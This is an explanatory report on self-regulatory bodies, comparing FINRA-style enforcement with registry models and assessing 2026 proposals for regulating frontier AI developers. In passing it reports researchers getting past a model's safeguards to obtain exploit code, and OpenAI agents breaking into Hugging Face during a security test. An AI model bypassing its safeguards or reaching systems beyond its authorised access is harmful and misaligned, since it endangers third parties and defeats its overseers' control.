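# Self-regulatory bodies for AI developers: registration and enforcement models

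## Registration and enforcement as two models of self-regulation

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that sets rules for the firms in an industry and is funded by them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit company that anyone who wants to run a securities brokerage in the United States must join. FINRA writes rules of conduct for brokers, inspects their books and can bar them from the business for life. Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. In 2026 Google, leading AI executives and parts of the US government proposed an SRO for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

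Some SROs answer only to their members. Others, such as FINRA, are supervised by a government agency that can approve, change or overturn their rules and penalties. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Supervised SROs have compulsory membership, and their rules legally bind members. The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies coordinate on risk. In April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Membership is voluntary, no statute backs the Forum and no agency oversees it.

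### Five functions and two models

An SRO has five possible functions: admitting firms, collecting fees, writing rules, inspecting members and punishing them. Admitting firms means deciding who may join and keeping a list of members. Inspection, which regulators call examination, means sending the SRO's own staff to look at a member's records, practices or products. Punishments range from a small fine to expulsion, which ends a firm's right to do business wherever membership is compulsory.

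Under the registration model, the body lists firms, collects fees and information from them and may set standards, but it leaves inspection and punishment to others or to no one. Under the enforcement model, the body registers firms and also inspects them, investigates violations and imposes penalties. American securities law includes enforcement in its definition of membership. Under the U.S. Code, a member of a registered securities association is a broker or dealer who agrees to be regulated by the association, and the association undertakes to enforce the member's compliance with the law and the association's rules. The broker's agreement is hardly voluntary, since a firm that does not join cannot trade.

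Real bodies form a range between the two models.

| Body and industry | Admits firms | Collects fees | Writes rules | Inspects | Punishes | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare registry | Yes | Usually | No | No | No | Varies |
| Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB): dealers and advisers in state and local government bonds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | SEC |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO): nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Yes, as standards | Yes | No fines; pressure from other members | None |
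| National Futures Association (NFA): futures and derivatives firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| FINRA: securities brokers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEC |

The MSRB inspects nobody, but dealers obey its rules because FINRA, the SEC and the banking agencies enforce them. A body on the registration model can therefore be part of a strict system if other organizations handle inspection and enforcement. INPO, which nuclear operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, sends teams to inspect power stations but has no legal power to fine an operator or shut a reactor. Whether a body inspects its members is also separate from whether the government supervises it, since a government agency supervises the MSRB but not INPO.

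Pure registries are rare among SROs. The closest example in AI is a government portal, where large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register with New York State by 1 January 2027. It is not a pure registry, because the law behind it also lets the state fine developers, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act*.

### How the securities model arose

Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before the federal government got involved. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 kept that arrangement but put the new SEC above the exchanges, with reserve powers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the decade, expected the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hoped never to use it. The Cato Institute quotes this phrase in an essay on AI regulation.

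Many brokers did not trade on an exchange. They dealt with one another through an informal network, mostly in stocks that no national exchange listed, and this over-the-counter market was small but growing, according to an older Cato Institute paper. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to this market by allowing dealers to form associations and register them with the SEC. The industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under that law. The law does not prevent a rival association from registering, but none ever has, according to an SEC staff memo on the regulation of trading venues.

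The legislators of 1934 suspected that self-regulators might lack diligence, or might use the arrangement to keep real regulation away. The Special Study of the securities markets (SEC, 1963) found this suspicion "not unwarranted". The NASD had adopted its policy on dealers' mark-ups, for example, in response to official prodding. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much wider power to review and rewrite the private bodies' rules and to enforce the law directly. In 2004 the SEC sought public comment on the basis of the whole system in its *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. The merger was meant to spare large brokers, which had belonged to both, from two rulebooks and two sets of inspectors.

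The exchanges could discipline brokers before any statute helped them, because a broker expelled from the trading floor lost access to the other brokers. An AI company can release a model without its competitors' permission. A self-regulatory body for frontier developers would therefore have little to take away from a member until a law, or a large customer such as the government, made membership valuable.

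### Four problems and an objection

Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) explains most fully why AI might need a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and names four problems.

The first is competitive pressure. If a company spends longer on safety, it releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next round of computing power. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spends on testing before release. Companies could in principle agree to slow down together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law.

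Outsiders cannot judge a model's risks without details of its training data, training methods and safety evaluations, and much of this is either secret or known only to the company's staff. Government pay scales and hiring rules make it hard for an agency to recruit these people. The technology also changes so quickly that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and the people who revise such rules must know the laboratories' most recent work.

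Thomas's last problem is irreversible harm. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, a court case afterwards cannot undo the harm, and the developer could not pay for the damage. He concludes that a model needs pre-deployment tests, which check it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public or the company's own staff can use it.

Only part of this supports a private body. Competitive pressure and irreversible harm call for binding rules and someone with the power to check compliance, and a public agency could provide both. A register of developers would do little about the pressure or the harm. The reasons for putting the industry in charge are its inside knowledge and speed. Thomas concedes in his July article that Congress could in theory let an agency charge the industry, pay what engineers earn elsewhere and skip the slower procedures for making rules. But he argues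 that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these features and has repeatedly given them to SROs. He is predicting that Congress will continue this pattern, and existing agencies weaken that prediction somewhat. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, although no salary on that scale approaches the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as the benchmark for a good AI engineer.

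An objection to self-regulation, as old as the 1934 Act, is that firms will not police themselves. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) includes several versions of it. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that "self-regulation is not viable" and that conflicts of interest are inevitable. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compares industry funding with the credit-rating business, where bond issuers pay for the ratings. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

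The strongest evidence in Kahn's article is that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so. The label is meant to warn investors about high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints and disciplinary events and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. That count may be too high, because SLCG works for law firms that litigate over securities, but the fact that FINRA labelled none does not depend on SLCG's judgement. FINRA holds every power that the enforcement model requires, so the objection is about how it uses them.

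Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts an SRO only as one part of AI regulation. Other critics fear that a private regulator would do too much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier Examiner article that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, which it described as "an administrative state inside the administrative state" because they are private but hold powers that belong to government. Under the Cato Institute's proposal, several competing private bodies would set standards, test models and audit companies, but any decision to suspend a release or shut a company out of the market would be made by a federal agency or wait for its prompt review. Because these private bodies would inspect companies but could not punish them on their own authority,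 they would be closer to INPO than to FINRA.

### The restrictions of 2026

The argument took on practical importance in June 2026, when the US government began to restrict individual AI models without a general rule for doing so. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could offer the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. As the law firm Alston & Bird points out, the order also disclaimed any authority to license AI models or clear them in advance.

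Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are versions of one model, released on June 9. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

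Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the most to gain from both claims. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

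While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and described the step as voluntary, but opposed it as a "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). When the limits ended in July, OpenAI said it had received a green light, but a White House official told Axios that the company had never needed one (*Scoop*, 2026).

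The government had started with punishment, one of the five functions. Commerce took a product off the market before anyone had settled how serious a gap in a model's safeguards must be to justify a recall, and the detailed examination came later, during the negotiations. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process with rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

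In September OpenAI said it was working with its rivals on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) likened the body to the regulator of American brokers. Later that month technology companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

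## Self-regulatory bodies proposed for AI developers

Four proposals for an American regulator of frontier developers appeared between April and July 2026, all drawing on FINRA. By September the federal effort had stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without a government supervisor, and the White House had settled for a page of voluntary commitments from six companies.

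Mark Thomas published the earliest of the four proposals in April. He called for a supervised SRO with compulsory membership, industry funding and pre-deployment tests, which fits the enforcement model. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June. It links to Thomas's article and repeats several of his reasons for a private body, but would give that body much less power than he proposed.

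### Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

Google has proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. FARO would deal only with the most capable models. Google prefers existing law, with some amendments, for chatbots and other everyday products.

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google would initially define these models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which other regulations already use. Google thinks this measure covers some models that pose little risk and misses others that pose a lot. It therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency in the Commerce Department, or FARO itself to replace the threshold promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully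 help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If FARO wrote the test, a board that includes industry representatives would decide which companies FARO's rules cover.

At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and commit to following it. The framework would define risk levels and the precautions for each. It would also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), plans for serious incidents, and internal oversight. Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

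Google calls these audits "procedural". A company with a lax framework would pass as long as it followed that framework, so during this period the system could be no stricter than the companies' own promises. Google acknowledges that most frontier developers already have such frameworks, so the new elements would be the annual outside check and the attestation. Once FARO had adopted benchmarks and technical standards, it could require developers to have their models audited against them.

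Google also wants three protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, in which a developer describes its own model. Companies could respond to the findings and propose a plan to fix the problems before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to FARO in confidence. There are good reasons not to publish a list of security weaknesses, and auditors normally let companies respond to a draft. But an auditor who sees mainly what the company has written about itself will struggle to find what the company left out, and outsiders could not judge the quality of reports they cannot read.

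Google does not make clear how far FARO could compel developers to comply. It describes the bodies it wants to imitate as private organizations that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", subject to a government agency's veto, and it wants FARO to enforce scientific measures of safety. But it names no penalty and does not explain what would happen to a developer that refused or failed an audit. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in the post that introduced the proposal, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Under the proposal, FARO could become a regulator with real powers or remain a standards body that collects reports.

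Google's list of precedents has the same ambiguity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid, can fine the companies it oversees, and so can FINRA. The American Medical Association is also on the list, but doctors can practise without joining it, and state medical boards issue and revoke their licences. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also listed, inspects and punishes the firms that audit listed companies, but the SEC appoints its members, so the accounting industry does not run it.

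Google leaves several other choices to the government, including which department would supervise FARO. It suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy. The board would mix independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not give the proportions or a formula for dividing the costs. FARO's staff could hold security clearances, and national security agencies would keep their separate early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Google also hopes that other countries would accept FARO's verification of a model as their own. That would save developers from repeated checks and give an American private body influence over which models people abroad can use.

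### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on X in mid-July. It differs from Google's mainly in who does the testing. Google would have audit firms review a developer's procedures, at least initially, while Hassabis would have the standards body run independent safety and security tests on the models, as Kahn reports. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that touch on national security, such as those in cybersecurity and biology. The body would also write the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models.

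The leading AI companies would pay for the body's staff and computing power. Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community, whose developers publish models for anyone to download. Kahn presumes the AI companies would also have seats. The body would encourage developers to publish system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks), maintain strong cybersecurity and fund safety research.

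Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Kahn says the period is at least 30 days, whereas the scheme in the June executive order allows early access for up to 30. A minimum would guarantee testers 30 days with a model, but a developer could comply with a maximum by handing the model over the day before launch.

Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model a company wants to distribute in the United States. This would give the body a way to enforce them, because a developer that skipped the tests would lose access to the American market. The requirement would also apply to foreign developers with American customers. Kahn compares the possible effect abroad to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many other countries' regulators follow in practice. The system would not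 cover a government that built a powerful model for its own military, since that government would not need to sell the model in America.

The proposal's weak point is the move from a voluntary system to a compulsory one. Someone has to decide that the tests work, and developers that dislike their results have a reason to argue that the tests don't. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, sees the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, dismissed the whole proposal as a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that wants to race ahead regardless of harm.

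Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Their support shows that a body of this kind would be politically possible, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a strict one, because praising a scheme that starts as voluntary commits a company to very little.

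### The Treasury's plan

Within days of Hassabis's post, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Under the plan, an independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. A White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

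The plan appealed to AI companies, which wanted something more predictable than June's export controls and release requests, and to Wall Street firms, which wanted protection against cyberattacks that use the new models. Unlike the other plans, it would have both industries help set the safety standards. Banks buy from the AI companies and could be harmed by their products, so they would have their own reasons to resist lax standards. But they have no special knowledge of biological weapons or of models that escape their developers' control, and they might care less about those risks than about hacking.

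Kahn justifies choosing the SEC by describing it as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. This is overstated, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, but the SEC does have the longest experience of this kind of supervision. However, it lacks a connection to AI development, because its work is to protect investors and keep securities markets orderly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shares on a stock exchange in July, although both were considering a listing. To judge whether a test for dangerous biological capabilities was good enough, the SEC would have to hire scientists or rely on those of another agency.

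Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or exactly what the SEC would do. The plan's chain of command resembles FINRA's, but too little is known to tell whether the plan would resemble FINRA in other ways.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its planned successor

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models and common practices. It publishes guidance, which Google suggests FARO could draw on for its rules. A company that ignores this guidance faces no penalty beyond losing the other members' good opinion.

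On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal of 14 July. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

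Almost everything public about SAFA's design comes from The Information's article and its unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its publisher, The Next Web, had not independently verified The Information's report. The many later articles repeat the same account, so their agreement adds little confidence.

According to that account, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what each company must do to keep its voluntary promises. This is useful because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone defines the tests. SAFA would also set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories. Outside auditors would also do most of the checking under Google's FARO plan,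 so whoever decides which auditors qualify would have considerable influence over how strict the checks are.

#### Why the federal route stalled

The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. Stan attributes the order's failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The two explanations are compatible, because open opposition from two of the country's largest technology companies would have strengthened the order's critics in the government. It is unclear whether the draft order grew out of Bessent's plan.

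The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections. A private body was the only option that didn't require the president's signature or a vote in Congress.

Recent events also gave the companies reasons to act quickly. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, during a security test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Hassabis backed him the same day and pointed to his own July proposal. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), however, Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and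 thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

#### What remains undecided

The largest open question is whether SAFA will test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government. Some members of the group planning SAFA doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and want to add tests to those it runs. They have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. CAISI has also had an unstable year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A private tester could run tests that CAISI can't, but if SAFA's tests replaced CAISI's, the government would lose much of its own ability to check what the companies tell it.

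SAFA's reach is uncertain too. It would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how a private body without a statute could apply standards to a company that had refused to join, unless large customers, insurers or the government demanded compliance. Some people in the industry fear instead that SAFA's standards will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will have little say in writing them.

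SAFA's planners have not set out its enforcement powers or membership rules. They have discussed candidates to lead it, though accounts differ slightly on whom the companies approached. 金融界 reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy until June, about becoming chief executive. ETV Bharat adds that they also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 reports that the companies had not formally approached some of the candidates. Other names include former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, as possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both parties and the research community might trust these people. Their reputations would help SAFA at the start but would not make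 up for any powers its founders left out.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubts that another organization will solve much, and thinks companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry about risk. The best test of that suspicion will be whether SAFA's members give it something they would rather keep, such as access to unreleased models or a say over release dates.

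### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the news about SAFA, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord creates no new organization. Each company undertakes to build a system of checks within its own walls, in four layers:

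- The company monitors its models during training and use. It watches for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and oversees the response.

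The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement with the audits that banks and listed companies undergo. US law requires listed companies to be audited to common standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their auditors. Under the accord, no agency supervises compliance, and there are no technical standards for what an auditor must test. SAFA could in time supply the standards and a list of qualified auditors, but the accord does not require its signatories to use them.

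Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the accord's commitments go little further than existing ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. More important, according to the newsletter, is a sentence in which the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards, because it might ease their fear of breaking antitrust law. The accord's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so Zuckerberg could sign such a document without giving up his position. The accord also leaves room for its steps to become "laws or regulations" over time.

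Members of the administration's AI task force followed up with the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a Reuters summary of the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The list of participants includes SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which Musk heads.

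These deadlines give outsiders specific dates against which to check general promises. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. But the auditors would start work up to a month before the companies' minimum standards were due. Because those standards are internal, a company could set itself an easy test, as with Google's procedural audits. The statement also does not specify whether the companies will publish the auditors' findings.

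### How the proposals compare

In the table, "not stated" means the proposal or agreement itself omits the detail, and "not reported" means press accounts of the plan omit it.

| Proposal or body | Joining compulsory? | Rules binding? | Who tests? | Who punishes? | Who supervises? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | Yes | Yes | Tests required before deployment | The SRO | A federal agency | Industry |
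| Google's FARO | Apparently, for anyone with a frontier model | Intended, but audits start as voluntary | Outside auditors | Not stated | A federal agency, not yet chosen | Industry |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first; testing could later become a condition of US distribution | At first encouraged only | The body, with government help on national security | Not reported | Federal government | Leading AI companies |
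| Bessent's plan | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | SEC | Not reported |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | Not the Forum | No one | No one | Members |
| SAFA | Undecided | Not reported | Outside testers; SAFA's own role undecided | Not reported | No one | Not reported |
| White House Accord | No | No | Each company and its external auditor | No one | No one | Not stated |

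Only Thomas's proposal clearly follows the enforcement model. The other three borrow FINRA's name and its place under a government agency, but none is known to include its power to punish. In its early years, FARO would follow the registration model by keeping a list of members, collecting their attestations and audit reports, and developing standards. Hassabis's body is closer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since it would examine the product itself without any known power to impose a fine. If testing became compulsory, the body would move to the enforcement model, because it could keep an AI system off the American market. Bessent's plan has too little detail to classify.

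As the press describes it, SAFA also fits the registration model. It would write standards and leave most of the work of checking compliance to others, much as the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board does for bond dealers. Unlike the board, it would have no partners to punish violators. The Frontier Model Forum is a looser association than either model describes. The accord has no central body, so neither model applies.

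The proposals that would give an SRO the most power are therefore the furthest from completion. A supervised SRO needs a statute, or at least agreement within the administration, while three companies can set up SAFA on their own. SAFA's founders could still design it so that a later law could add a supervisor and penalties, and Hassabis's proposal includes a similar step. Much depends on whether SAFA's standards are precise enough for a government agency to enforce.

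### A federal agency or company charters

Under other proposals, the government would keep the power to punish companies. Amodei, whose own company is helping to plan SAFA, nevertheless favours a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs before airlines can fly them and can ground unsafe fleets. Such an agency would have legal penalties from its first day, and no AI company would sit on its board. It would still need the industry's knowledge. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would regulate AI companies through their charters, the legal documents under which corporations exist. A government that grants a charter can attach duties to it and revoke it if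 the company breaks them. This gives the government power over the whole company, including its directors, whereas a testing regime deals with one model at a time. But revoking the charter of a company on which millions of customers depend is so drastic that officials might never do it, so a charter system would also need smaller penalties and inspectors.

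## Who must register and what registration achieves

Any scheme for regulating AI companies must define which companies it covers and have a way to make them join. Before a brokerage makes its first trade, its owners must persuade FINRA's staff that the firm has the money, people and procedures to obey the rules. AI developers will have to provide little more than names, addresses and a payment to join New York's register, which opens when the state's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

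### Getting into FINRA

FINRA's *1013. New Member Application and Interview* requires a new firm to submit a detailed business plan, a balance sheet no more than 30 days old and a monthly forecast of income and expenses for its first year. The firm must explain where its capital comes from and name everyone who has financed the business or plans to. It must also submit its written procedures for supervising staff, describe its record-keeping system and provide its plans for staying open if its computers fail.

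The firm must disclose to FINRA its own history and that of the people who will work for it, including investigations by any regulator, lawsuits and customer complaints over investments, and criminal cases other than minor traffic violations. It must also disclose whether anyone was dismissed, or allowed to resign, after an investigation into a possible breach of securities rules. Firms and their brokers report much of this history to the Central Registration Depository, a database that FINRA runs, and anyone can look up a good part of it free on FINRA's BrokerCheck website.

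FINRA's staff can reject a substantially incomplete application within 30 days. Otherwise they ask for whatever is missing and then hold a compulsory interview. They must show the applicant any information from other sources that they intend to rely on. They must also give the applicant a written decision within 30 days of the interview or of receiving the last documents, whichever is later. If staff have not decided within 180 days of the filing, the applicant can ask FINRA's board to order a decision.

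FINRA's *1014. Department Decision* sets fourteen standards for admission. A few concern paperwork. Others require enough capital for the planned business, working financial controls, and supervisors with at least one year of direct experience or two of related experience. One very broad standard requires that FINRA have no information indicating that the applicant may evade the law or FINRA's rules.

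FINRA presumes that it should refuse an applicant whose record includes problems such as another regulator's adverse decision on a licence, a pending criminal charge, a regulatory investigation or unpaid arbitration awards to customers. The applicant can overcome this presumption by showing that it meets every standard despite its history. If it falls short on a standard, FINRA can reject it or admit it with restrictions, and must explain in writing which concern each restriction addresses. The admitted firm then signs an agreement to follow the restrictions and to seek approval for changes in its ownership, control or business operations. It can later apply to have a restriction removed, according to FINRA's *Membership Decision*.

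Parts of this procedure would transfer badly to AI. One of the fourteen standards compares a firm's controls with those regularly used in the securities business, but frontier AI has few settled practices to compare against because the companies still write their own safety frameworks. FINRA also vets firms before they open, whereas the most important members of an AI body would already have millions of customers, so nobody would expect the body to refuse a company such as Google.

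Conditional admission is a more useful precedent. An AI body could admit a laboratory on the condition that it improve the security of its model weights by a set date. It could also treat a much more capable model as a business change that needs approval. The body's staff would have to make these decisions, as FINRA's staff do, because a developer's rivals would gain from any delay.

### What makes firms join

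The Securities Exchange Act bars a registered broker from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. Firms that trade only on an exchange of which they are members are exempt. CertFuel's *FINRA Membership and Continuing Membership*, a guide for exam candidates, notes that an ordinary firm needs its SEC registration, its FINRA membership and any state registration before it does business.

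In the futures industry, firms help enforce the membership requirement. The National Futures Association (NFA) adopted Bylaw 1101 in 1981. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CPO Compliance Series*, the bylaw prohibits members from doing business with, or on behalf of, a non-member that has to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). If a fund manager has to register but doesn't join the NFA, no member broker can handle the fund's trades.

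Government rules came later and in stages. The Commodity Exchange Act allows a registered futures association to adopt compulsory membership rules, and the CFTC has ordered one group of firms after another to join such an association. According to a presentation by FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade association, the CFTC started in 1983 with futures commission merchants, the brokers who hold customers' money. It added swap dealers in 2012, and commodity pool operators, trading advisers and introducing brokers in 2015. Pool operators need a broker to trade, so the bylaw had put pressure on them to join for about three decades before the CFTC required it.

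Members have a strong reason to check whom they deal with. According to FIA's *NFA Bylaw 1101 compliance* (2016), the bylaw's terms impose strict liability, so a member can break it without intending to. Under such a rule, a public list of members is valuable because it lets a broker check a new customer in minutes.

Cloud companies could fill the broker's role in AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers, and a self-regulatory body they belonged to could forbid them from hosting frontier models from non-members. But without a statute, such a rule would be an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival, and courts are hostile to such agreements. SAFA has no equivalent of the law that authorises the NFA's membership rules.

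The laws that allow compulsory membership also limit an association's power to exclude applicants. For futures associations, OpenJurist's *7 USC 21* opens membership to anyone registered under the Act, with specified exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) adds that an association may not structure its dues as a barrier to entry. For securities associations, OpenJurist's *15 USC 78o3* requires a fair procedure for denying membership. An AI body would need similar limits even more, because without them a handful of direct competitors would control who could enter their market.

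### Registration without inspection

The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) registers firms, but other bodies inspect and punish them. Congress created it in 1975, after the market in state and local government bonds had quickly grown too large for informal standards, according to NABL, the association of American bond lawyers. The SEC, FINRA or a federal banking regulator enforces the MSRB's rules, depending on the type of firm.

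Registering with the MSRB is mostly paperwork. Under the MSRB's *Request for Comment on Proposed Rule Change to Consolidate Registration Requirements*, a firm must first register with the SEC and notify FINRA or its banking regulator, if either is responsible for it. It then completes Form A-12. Registration takes effect once the MSRB has confirmed that the form is complete and processed the fees, according to an SEC notice. The MSRB's registration manual requires firms to update the form within 30 days of a change and affirm it every year. The MSRB doesn't need FINRA's interview and fourteen standards because other regulators have already dealt with the firm and will inspect it later.

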